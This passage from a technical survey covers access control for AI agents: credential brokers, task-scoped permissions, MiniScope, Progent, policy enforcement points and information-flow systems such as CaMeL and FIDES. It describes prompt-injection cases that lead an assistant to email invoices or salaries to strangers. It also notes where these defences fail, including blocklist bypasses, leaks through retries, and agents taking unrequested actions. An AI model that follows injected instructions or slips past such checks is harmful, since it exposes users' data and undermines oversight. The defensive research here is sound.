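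Hartman's broker would approve low-risk operations automatically, send moderate-risk ones to a person as a notification, and require a person's immediate approval, with a second login factor, for destructive or administrative ones. The approval step could stop a misled agent from deleting a database, but it would be less useful against a harmful email that looks like the many harmless ones the agent sends.

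The broker also plants canary credentials, decoys with no legitimate use. If anyone tries one, the broker revokes all of the agent's credentials, isolates its sessions and alerts the security team. This would probably catch a thief who tries every key they find, but not a misled agent that uses only its normal tools.

A broker is itself a valuable target, for the same reason that Drift and LiteLLM were. Hartman argues that the split limits the damage, because someone who breaks into the part that approves requests gets no credentials, and someone who breaks into the credential store can't approve requests. The second protection is weak if the store contains permanent keys, since a thief could use them directly without any approval.

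The better protection is to store fewer permanent keys. Hartman recommends workload identity federation, in which a cloud provider accepts short-lived proof of the agent's identity from the company's own system and issues a temporary credential in return. Older and proprietary services often don't support this, so the broker would still have to keep permanent keys for them.

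## Limiting permissions and checking each call

Short-lived tokens, bound keys and brokers make Mara's access harder to steal, but a misled assistant can still use all of it. In response, her employer can give the assistant less access for each task and check every call before it takes effect.

### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is the set of actions it can really carry out once every limit applies. A cautious system makes this the overlap of three sets:

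`effective authority = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs`

Suppose Mara asks the assistant for her invoice summary. The assistant's database role can read every table in the finance database, but Mara is not allowed to see salaries.

| Action | Mara may | The assistant may | The task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read November's supplier invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
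| Read the salary table | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete an invoice record | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Email invoices to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The first two sets are enough to stop Mara from borrowing the assistant's rights, as long as the call to the service identifies her as the user. AWS lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

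Those two sets don't stop an injected instruction that stays within Mara's own rights. If a supplier's email leads the model to send invoices to a stranger, only the third set blocks the call, because Mara and the assistant both have permission to send mail. But if Mara has asked the assistant to answer suppliers' questions, sending mail outside the company is part of the task, and a reply that follows the injected instruction can pass all three tests.

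Companies already keep records of what their staff and programs may do, but a person or program still has to work out which permissions each task needs. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that judges the task's context, and a list of forbidden combinations. An agent's permissions can also change during a task. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. In a severe disruption, it might lose the authority to trade on its own and only be allowed to make recommendations. Its authority could recover later, but never exceed the limit its principal set.

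### Permissions cut to the task

Databases offer some of the most precise limits. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could create a role for invoice work like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE invoice_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON invoices TO invoice_reader;

ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_suppliers ON invoices FOR SELECT
  TO invoice_reader
  USING (clerk = current_setting('app.user'));
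```

The first two lines create a role that can read the invoice table but not change it. The rest is a row-level rule that makes the database return only the current clerk's invoices. The tool server has to set `app.user` to Mara and prevent the model's queries from changing it, or the rule protects nothing. Some roles, such as the one in the Supabase case, are also exempt from row-level rules.

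For access tokens, RFC 9396, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets a program request a structured description of an action instead of a broad scope. If Mara wanted the assistant to answer one supplier, the request might contain:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_reply",
  "locations": ["mail-tool-server"],
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "accounts@supplier.example",
  "max_messages": 1
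}]
```

The service's developer defines each type and its fields. The consent screen can then show Mara the recipient, and the mail tool server can refuse any other address. Something still has to turn Mara's sentence into those fields, however. Surapani and colleagues think such requests help but don't close the gap between a task in ordinary language and a permission that software can enforce.

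The details of an approval can also be lost before a request reaches the service. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user approves sending one summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records the content and recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but doesn't specify either. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would also deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the service has to receive the restrictions, or another component has to enforce them before the request arrives.

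It matters when an agent holds authority, as well as how much it holds. Hartman's broker issues authority just in time, so an agent gets it only when a particular call requires it. The agent still needs a credential to make that request. Surapani and colleagues therefore use one that only identifies the agent and keep it separate from the authority to act, because a first credential that also carried authority could give access to everything the agent can request.

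A system can authorise every call correctly and still leave an agent with permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a permission's lifetime. PORTICO, which Rashidi (2026) describes in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, addresses the second by withdrawing a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. Mara's assistant would lose the right to send mail once it had sent the reply.

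### How MiniScope chooses permissions

An administrator can set permissions by hand for a job that never changes, but Mara's requests vary from day to day. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of permissions for services that use OAuth scopes. It sits between the agent and the user's accounts, and the agent starts with no permissions.

MiniScope first reads each service's public documentation to find which methods, or operations, each scope allows. It ranks one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same methods and more. Scope names turned out to be a poor guide to breadth. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only public events allows more methods than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. This example also shows a weakness in the ranking, which considers the methods a scope allows but not how much data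 they reach.

The agent then submits its plan, a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope chooses scopes by solving an optimisation problem:

```
minimise    Σ cost(v) · x(v)
such that   at least one chosen scope covers each planned call
```

Here `x(v)` is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope `v` and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of methods the scope allows. Suppose a plan needs methods a and b. One scope allows a and c, another allows b and d, and a third allows a, b and e. Picking the narrowest scope for each call gives the first two, which together allow 4 methods, but the third scope alone covers both calls and allows only 3.

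Which set of scopes is best depends on how developers score them. Counting the methods each set allows treats reading a calendar and deleting it as equally serious, although Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures. Two sets can also tie, with each allowing something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique.

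If the plan requires more access than the user has granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow the extra access once, for this session, always or not at all. It keeps the real credentials and gives the agent a session token. MiniScope checks each call the agent makes against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential only if the call passes.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. It added 1–6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the best set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. The comparison favours MiniScope, since its own measure defines the best set. But some of the models' choices would fail by any measure, because they wouldn't have let the agent finish the task.

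They also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed.

| Connector | Methods allowed by the permissions it requested | Methods allowed by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
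| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only read features, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have changed the connectors since.

MiniScope can catch an injection that needs new permissions. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan includes deletion, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to the mailbox, and the user can refuse. MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope. Once Mara has allowed the assistant to send mail, it can write to anyone.

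### A policy enforcement point step by step

To catch a call with the wrong recipient, something has to inspect the arguments as well as the scope. A policy enforcement point is a component that allows or blocks each call according to a policy. It needs to do six things:

1. Intercept the call before it has any effect, and refuse it if the tool is unknown.
2. Check the arguments and convert them to a standard form, so that two spellings of an address get the same answer.
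3. Take the user's and the agent's identities from a verified token, not from anything the model wrote.
4. Look up the earlier calls that the policy refers to.
5. Apply the rules, starting with those that forbid something, and refuse the call if no rule allows it.
6. Record the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

A policy for Mara's summary might look like this:

```
task     summarise supplier invoices for November 2026
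user     mara
agent    office-assistant
expires  30 November 2026, 12:00

forbid   send_mail       if any recipient is outside the company
allow    search_mail     if after >= 2026-11-01 and before <= 2026-11-30
allow    read_message    if a search in this task returned the id
allow    query_invoices  if month = 2026-11
allow    send_mail       if to = mara
allow    run_code        if the sandbox has no network and no keys
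refuse   everything else
```

Suppose the assistant opens one of the messages it found, and a sentence in that message leads the model to propose sending the invoices to a stranger.

| Step | `read_message(id = "m-07")` | `send_mail(to = "stranger@outside.example")` |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Known tool | Known tool |
| Arguments | Valid identifier | Valid address, outside the company |
| Identity | Mara and her assistant | Mara and her assistant |
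| History | The search at 10:42 returned `m-07` | Not needed for this rule |
| Decision | Allowed by the `read_message` rule | Refused by the `forbid` rule |
| Record | Call, identities, rule, time, "allowed" | Call, identities, rule, time, "refused" |

The host returns the refusal to the model as a result, so the assistant can carry on with the summary.

This policy doesn't limit the search words, so a misled model could search November's mail for "salary" and open the letter from the personnel department. Requiring the word "invoice" would prevent that search, but the assistant would then miss an email from a supplier who wrote "bill" instead.

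### Progent

Few people would write a policy like this for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write it. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read any outside text, and it produces rules much like Mara's. Ordinary software then checks every call against them.

The policy often has to change during the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs two more tools for reading and one for posting. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, which would require a tool for sending email. Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both reach the agent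 as text in an email.

Progent's policy model can propose changes, but it can't put every change into effect itself. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refuses:

`expansion if some call c exists: new policy allows c, and old policy refuses c`

If a policy change allows no calls that the old policy blocked, Progent applies it automatically. A change that allows any new call needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. An attacker who misleads the policy model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

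Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, using GPT-4o.

| Test | Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
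| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

They report that agents completed about as many user tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. With other models as the agent, task completion without an attack was about the same or slightly lower under Progent. Updating the policy also let agents complete more tasks than keeping the first one fixed.

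The 1.0% figure is limited evidence of the solver's effectiveness. Every expansion was approved automatically, so the solver couldn't block anything, and the protection came from the rules that the policy model wrote. Attackers can manipulate that model too, although attacks aimed at it raised the success rate only marginally. The AgentDojo set-up also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, so it mainly tested whether the policies restricted tools that take actions.

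GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models resist more attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The relative reduction is still large, but Progent prevents fewer attacks than it does with GPT-4o.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over another. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Hand-written rules by Shi and colleagues stopped all of these attacks, but this depended on knowing which tools to trust.

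Open Agent Passport, another system that checks each call against fixed rules, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, according to Rashidi. Its developers assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement software.

### Rules about sequences of calls

A rule about a single call can't express that the assistant may read the payroll table or write to an outsider, but not do one after the other. Zhou and Zhang describe a 2026 system by Palumbo and colleagues that records an agent's work as a graph of events and checks it against rules in Datalog, a language for logical rules. In simplified form, a rule for Mara's assistant could be:

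```
refuse(S) :- call(S, send_mail, To), outside(To),
             call(R, query_payroll, _), earlier(R, S).
```

This rule refuses call `S` if it sends mail to an outside address and an earlier call `R` queried the payroll table. The software looks up both events in the graph, so the number of harmless calls between them doesn't matter.

The rule is crude because it also blocks a supplier's reply that has nothing to do with payroll. An administrator could limit the rule to a single task, but then it would miss salaries the assistant had saved in its memory. Such rules also cover only events that the monitoring software observes.

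### Checks in the host, at a gateway and at the service

| Place | What it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Mara's request, what the model has read, and every call the host makes | Actions inside a script, and anyone using the credential from elsewhere |
| Gateway | The token, the tool name and, if it reads the body, the arguments, for every agent behind it | Tools that don't go through it, and usually the user's task |
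| Service | The actual records and their current state, for every request by any route | Usually the task, and often the user |

According to Surapani and colleagues, checks closer to the data are harder to bypass but have less information about the task than checks closer to the model. They recommend using several. The host could enforce Mara's task policy, the gateway could block outside mail for every agent in the company, and the database could refuse salary queries even if the other two failed.

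Host checks aren't always technically difficult. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses a coding toolkit called Pi, which signals each call before making it and lets an added program block it. But many developers would have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call.

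Gateways also miss some tool calls. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tool servers. This setup requires no change to the agent, but it misses calls to tools built into the agent.

#### Code that bypasses the check

When the assistant runs a script, the enforcement point receives one call to `run_code`. If the script opens its own network connection or reads a file, it makes no further tool call for the host or gateway to check.

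Some developers try to block dangerous commands by listing them, but the same action can take many forms. Rashidi reports a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

A sandbox without network access blocks all outside connections, whatever code runs in it, while a list of forbidden commands would have to include every harmful wording. Mara's policy therefore sets conditions on the sandbox rather than on the script. Sandboxing doesn't establish whether an email serves the task, so calls must also be checked.

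#### Changes between check and use

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the enforcement point approves a payment to "supplier 88", and someone changes that supplier's bank details a minute later. If the payment system looks up the account only when it sends the money, it pays an account that nobody checked.

One fix is to look up the actual object first, then check at the moment of use that the action will still affect that same object. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that does this for coding agents. In the payment example, the approval would include the account number, and the payment system would reject a payment to any other account.

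An agent's permissions can also change between approval and execution. Shajari describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. In Shajari's design, every approval carries a version number, and each change in the agent's authority raises the current number. The last check before the order takes effect compares the two numbers and rejects an approval from version 41 once the current version is 42. The design worked in a test with a simulated broker, but a real service would also have to prevent any change between that check and the order itself.

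Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same problem at start-up. It asks users whether they trust a project, but some versions could run the project's code before they answered. Anthropic has fixed this.

### Human approval

A person can judge things that no rule anticipates, such as whether a supplier has moved to a new bank. Zhu and colleagues found four practices in existing products. Some products ask the user before every call, and others ask only before risky ones, as OpenAI's Codex does for network access. Some ask only once, when the user connects an account, and others never ask.

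Frequent permission prompts can turn approval into a habit. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of requests, but this doesn't prove that they had stopped reading, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. If users refused the other 7% without regard to risk, though, prompts would stop only about 7 of every 100 harmful calls. A better test would mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

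Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse, covering 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The review suggests holding an agent's changes back so that a person can inspect and undo them, which works for files but not for an email that has already been sent.

Another approach is to ask users for approval less often. In AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that required approval. MiniScope asks for permission for groups of related operations, and in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it interrupted between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A simulated security-conscious user answered about a quarter as many prompts as with a separate permission for every method. The users were simulated with simple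 rules or a language model, so the results show how often MiniScope would ask but not how well people would answer.

The 0% result for Progent with human review has a similar limit. It depends on the assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness and would refuse an unrestricted permission to send money or a suspicious new recipient. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would make those decisions.

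Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the exact action, its arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the action, and to let the user narrow the request as well as accept or refuse it. If Mara learned that a proposed email to a stranger came from a sentence in a supplier's message, she would have a much better reason to refuse than if she saw only "Send email?". But the host can't always identify that sentence.

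Even if a user answers a confirmation prompt carefully, the answer may not reach the service that needs it, so under the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an on-screen confirmation doesn't count as authorisation until the authorisation server has turned it into something the service can verify. A structured request under RFC 9396 could name the recipient Mara approved, so that the host couldn't reuse her approval for a different recipient.

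### When nobody knows what the task needs

All of these methods need a description of what the task requires, and often nobody can give one at the start. Mara may not know that one supplier sends its invoices through a website until the assistant has read that supplier's email. A narrow policy written beforehand would block legitimate work, while one that allows for every possibility would be nearly as broad as the access it was meant to replace.

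One response is to start with narrow permissions and expand them later. MiniScope and Progent both do this, but their protection then depends on who approves the expansion. Progent's first policy alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, which suggests that many expansions are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the clear goals in many of the benchmark's requests. A vaguer request, such as "Deal with the emails from our suppliers", would be a harder basis for a first policy.

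Another approach is to predict an upper limit on the permissions an agent will need before it reads anything an outsider could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* does this for coding tasks, and helper agents can receive only permissions within that limit. Injected instructions can't influence the prediction because the agent reads them later, but the prediction also can't account for legitimate discoveries made during the task. If the limit is too high, an attacker can do more with the agent's permissions.

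Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. Choosing a plan often requires less access than carrying it out. Mara's assistant could read the subject lines and senders of November's emails, work out what it needs, and then ask for access to particular messages. But exploration can also expose private information, since a subject line may reveal a dismissal or an illness.

They also point out that a task can have several workable plans, so least privilege depends on which one the agent chooses. An assistant could analyse approved records on the company's own computer, or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside service. A system such as MiniScope could find the smallest permissions for the second plan and still grant far more than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look for an adequate plan that fits its current permissions before it asks for more:

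`permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions already granted`

Choosing a less intrusive plan could reduce both the agent's access and the number of permission prompts, but something has to judge whether that plan is good enough. Plans can also be hard to rank, for example when one needs more private data inside the company and another sends a small amount to an outsider.

None of these replies removes the uncertainty, and they fail in different ways. For a payment, a company might fix the recipient in advance and accept that this blocks some work. For a search of public documents, it could let the agent explore freely, because a mistaken search usually does little harm.

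### What the surveys find missing

Surapani and colleagues name enforcement during a task as the main unsolved problem besides limits on aggregation. Cloud companies already let an operator restrict which categories of tools an agent may use. But these controls don't record which of the user's tasks justifies a call, or whether the call is safe given what the agent has already read.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on coding agents and related systems and found that every enforcement method assumed an honest policy author, so none addressed mistakes in the policy. If Mara's administrator typed the wrong month, even a perfect enforcement point would apply it. Researchers have also almost never run the same tests on sandboxes and permission systems, so there is little basis for choosing between them.

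Rashidi also cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, with no attacker involved. None of the access-control papers in the review tested whether its method would prevent them. A task policy might stop many of these actions, but only those that need a permission the task doesn't.

Benchmarks can also miss excessive permissions. If an agent could have deleted a database but happened not to, a test that checks only its actions records a success. Zhou and Zhang want future benchmarks to measure the unauthorised actions an agent could still take, as well as those it takes.

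#### Limits on cumulative access

Many policies treat each agent or call separately, so several small permissions can add up to a large one. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises the purchase of one item. The main agent passes the job to two other agents and allows each to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user receives two items.

The agents need a shared record. Before buying, an agent has to check that the item is still available within the user's limit and reserve it in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Banks and online shops already use such reservations, but they are harder to use with agents. If a purchase times out, an ordinary program repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change the order or try another shop, which has no record of the first attempt.

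The system also has to either release or keep the reservation while the result is unknown. The agents may buy a second item if it is released too early, or never buy one if it is kept indefinitely. Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping the reservation until the shop confirms what happened, which works only with shops that can report it.

Information is harder to limit than money or purchases, which can be counted, because what a record reveals depends on what the agent already has, as with marketing's two monthly pay totals. Surapani and colleagues mention limits on the number of queries, restrictions on purpose and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but as directions for research rather than settled answers.

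Administrators can find some dangerous combinations of permissions before any agent runs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining how the permissions of different agents combine across a company. If one agent can read payroll data and pass messages to another that can email outsiders, an administrator could separate them or require approval for that route. This method doesn't find pairs of records that look harmless separately but reveal a salary when combined.

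## Controlling where data may go

A rule about the order of calls, such as a ban on external email after a payroll query, applies regardless of what the email contains. Information-flow control instead tracks the data itself. The host labels data when a tool returns it, keeps the labels attached while the agent combines and rewrites the data, and checks them before a call sends anything out.

### Labels and joins

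The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the basic rules in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply them to agents. Labels have an order, in which `A ⊑ B` means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B. Every pair of labels also has a join, `A ⊔ B`, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Mathematicians call such a set of labels a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice). The host then needs only two rules:

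```
derived data:  label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)    if z comes from x and y
sending:       allowed only if label(argument) ⊑ label(sink)
```

A label can be the set of people who may read the data. The join of two labels is then their overlap, because a person may read a combined document only if they may read both parts. Suppose the readers of the payroll table are Mara, the payroll clerk and the finance director. In the payroll leak, something misleads Mara's assistant into emailing salaries to an outsider.

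| Step | Readers of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `query_payroll` returns November's salaries | Mara, payroll clerk, finance director | Allowed |
| The model writes an email based on them | The same three people, at most | No call to check yet |
| `send_mail` to an outside address | The outsider is not one of them | Refused |

The host blocks the mail call before it reaches the tool server, although Mara's token permits sending mail. The host would allow the same email to the finance director. Rewording the salaries or adding them up doesn't remove the label, because the label comes from the inputs. If the assistant saves the salaries in its memory, the host has to save the label too. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps labels from one request to the next.

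Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used, so Costa and colleagues label the model's output with the join of the labels of everything in the context. Once the payroll table is there, the host refuses to send a supplier any reply, even one that mentions no salaries. For an ordinary agent, labels used this way are hardly better than the crude rule about the order of calls. They become much more useful if the host keeps restricted data out of the context.

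### Labels for trust

Labels can also record integrity, meaning how far the host can trust the data. In the simplest version, data are either trusted, like Mara's request, or untrusted, like a supplier's email. Anything derived from both is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues combine two policies. The confidentiality policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if both the decision to make the call and its arguments came from trusted data. A finer version can apply different rules to different arguments. For an email, the host could require the recipient's address to come from trusted data but accept a body based on a web search, so that a stranger's text could appear in the message without affecting where it is sent.

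| Email | Integrity policy | Confidentiality policy |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's message leads the assistant to send salaries to a stranger | Fails | Fails |
| A supplier's message leads it to send salaries to the finance director | Fails | Passes |
| Mara asks it to send the payroll total to an outside accountant | Passes | Fails |

An operator can require a tool call to satisfy both policies or only one of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either one for tools that send data out, on the grounds that a release decided on trusted information is probably deliberate. This lets Mara's accountant receive the total and still stops the stranger. It doesn't stop the model from picking the wrong accountant by mistake, because that decision would also be based on trusted data.

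### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal for an agent with two models, where only the one without tools reads untrusted text.

Suppose Mara asks the assistant to send November's invoice total to Daniel, whose address is in the notes of yesterday's meeting. A simplified plan might be:

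```python
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Daniel's email address", notes)
total   = invoice_total(month="2026-11")
send_mail(to=address, body=total)
```

The system works in five steps:

1. The planning model reads Mara's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan line by line, makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never sees.
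3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address in a fixed format. It can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. `address` inherits the tags of `notes`.
5. Before each call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a tool call, because the plan already exists. If the planning model wrote branches into the plan, the notes can influence which one the interpreter takes.

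The instruction can still change the address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw in the two-model design. CaMeL handles it in steps 4 and 5. Because the address came from an untrusted file, the policy can block the email or require Mara's approval.

Experiments confirm that fixing the plan isn't enough. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents that run on small models, ties sensitive arguments to values in the user's request. With that check removed, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, although agents also completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks when not under attack.

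*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. In its example, a quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply that the plan then sends to an outsider. With CaMeL's tags, the interpreter never sends the reply, whatever the quarantined model writes. As a practical condition of the proof, the system should reveal at most which tool it refused, because an attacker who can see the arguments of refused calls may learn private data from them.

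### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model must write its plan before seeing any data. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. The context starts out trusted. When a tool returns something with a stricter label, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's date but not its body.

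The model can pass a hidden value to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model without tools extract information from it. If neither is enough, the model can read the value directly. The whole context then takes on the value's label, and the host blocks later calls that require trusted data.

FIDES also offers a compromise for decisions that depend on an email. The separate model can answer a question such as "does this contain a meeting request?" with only yes or no. A one-bit answer leaves little room for an injected instruction, so a policy might let the planner act on it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a short answer can still have large consequences. If the question is whether someone has approved a draft for external release, a false "yes" could lead the agent to publish it. The system therefore has to check who may give the answer as well as limit its length. Costa and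 colleagues left this feature out of their tests.

### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks and injection attacks. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
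| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables let agents complete some of the tasks that label checks had blocked, except in travel tasks. Many travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel result to 68%.

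After a manual review, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without label checks and none on FIDES with the checks. Hiding the data therefore didn't stop every attack by itself. The result with the checks also depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen.

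*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran tests on an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. A version of CaMeL tuned for the benchmark might do better. Policy checks seem to account for much of the loss in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

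CaMeL also takes more resources to run. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), its models processed 2.82 times as much input text as an undefended agent's on the median task and generated 2.73 times as much output. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

### What 2026 work has improved

#### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label checks because it counts every refused call as a failure but doesn't count the human approvals that the undefended baseline agent would in practice need for each consequential action. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete with no approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, completed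 59.1%.

Prudentia is built on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies, so the model can take them into account when planning. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

#### Labels between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a security gap when several CaMeL agents work together. If Mara's assistant inserts a supplier's text into its instruction to the finance agent, the finance agent's planning model treats the instruction as trusted, so the supplier can influence its plan. The paper's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The instruction can't depend on anything a tool returned, and the data travel in hidden variables with their labels.

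They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks per model.

| Set-up | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| Each agent runs CaMeL separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These agents had no policies on where data could go, so although the tests show that attackers couldn't add steps to a plan, they don't show that private data stayed private.

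The restrictions reduced task completion less with newer models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the completion rate of separate CaMeL agents was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents, but only 13.4 points lower with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With those two models, Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by less than one further point.

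The strongest models also needed less protection from these attacks. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore reduced the number of tasks completed with GPT-5.5 without preventing any attack that would have succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that participants in a large public competition broke every leading model tested. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends on attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

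#### Checking the plan and the tracking

CaMeL normally detects a forbidden call only when execution reaches it, perhaps after an hour of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If it finds one, the planning model can use that path to repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

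Garby and colleagues examined how CaMeL tracks data. In one example, a plan emails the word "ok" to a stranger only if a new employee earns more than €4,000. The email doesn't state the salary, but its arrival reveals that the salary is above that amount. CaMeL refuses to send it. CaMeL can miss less direct leaks, however, because it raises a variable's label only on the branch that the plan takes. If the salary makes the plan skip a branch that would have changed a variable, that variable can keep its public label even though its unchanged value reveals something about the salary.

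They also found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a refusal. Each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, so many retries could reveal all of it. FIDES deliberately doesn't track leaks through an agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues think tracking them would block almost every public action once an agent had read anything secret.

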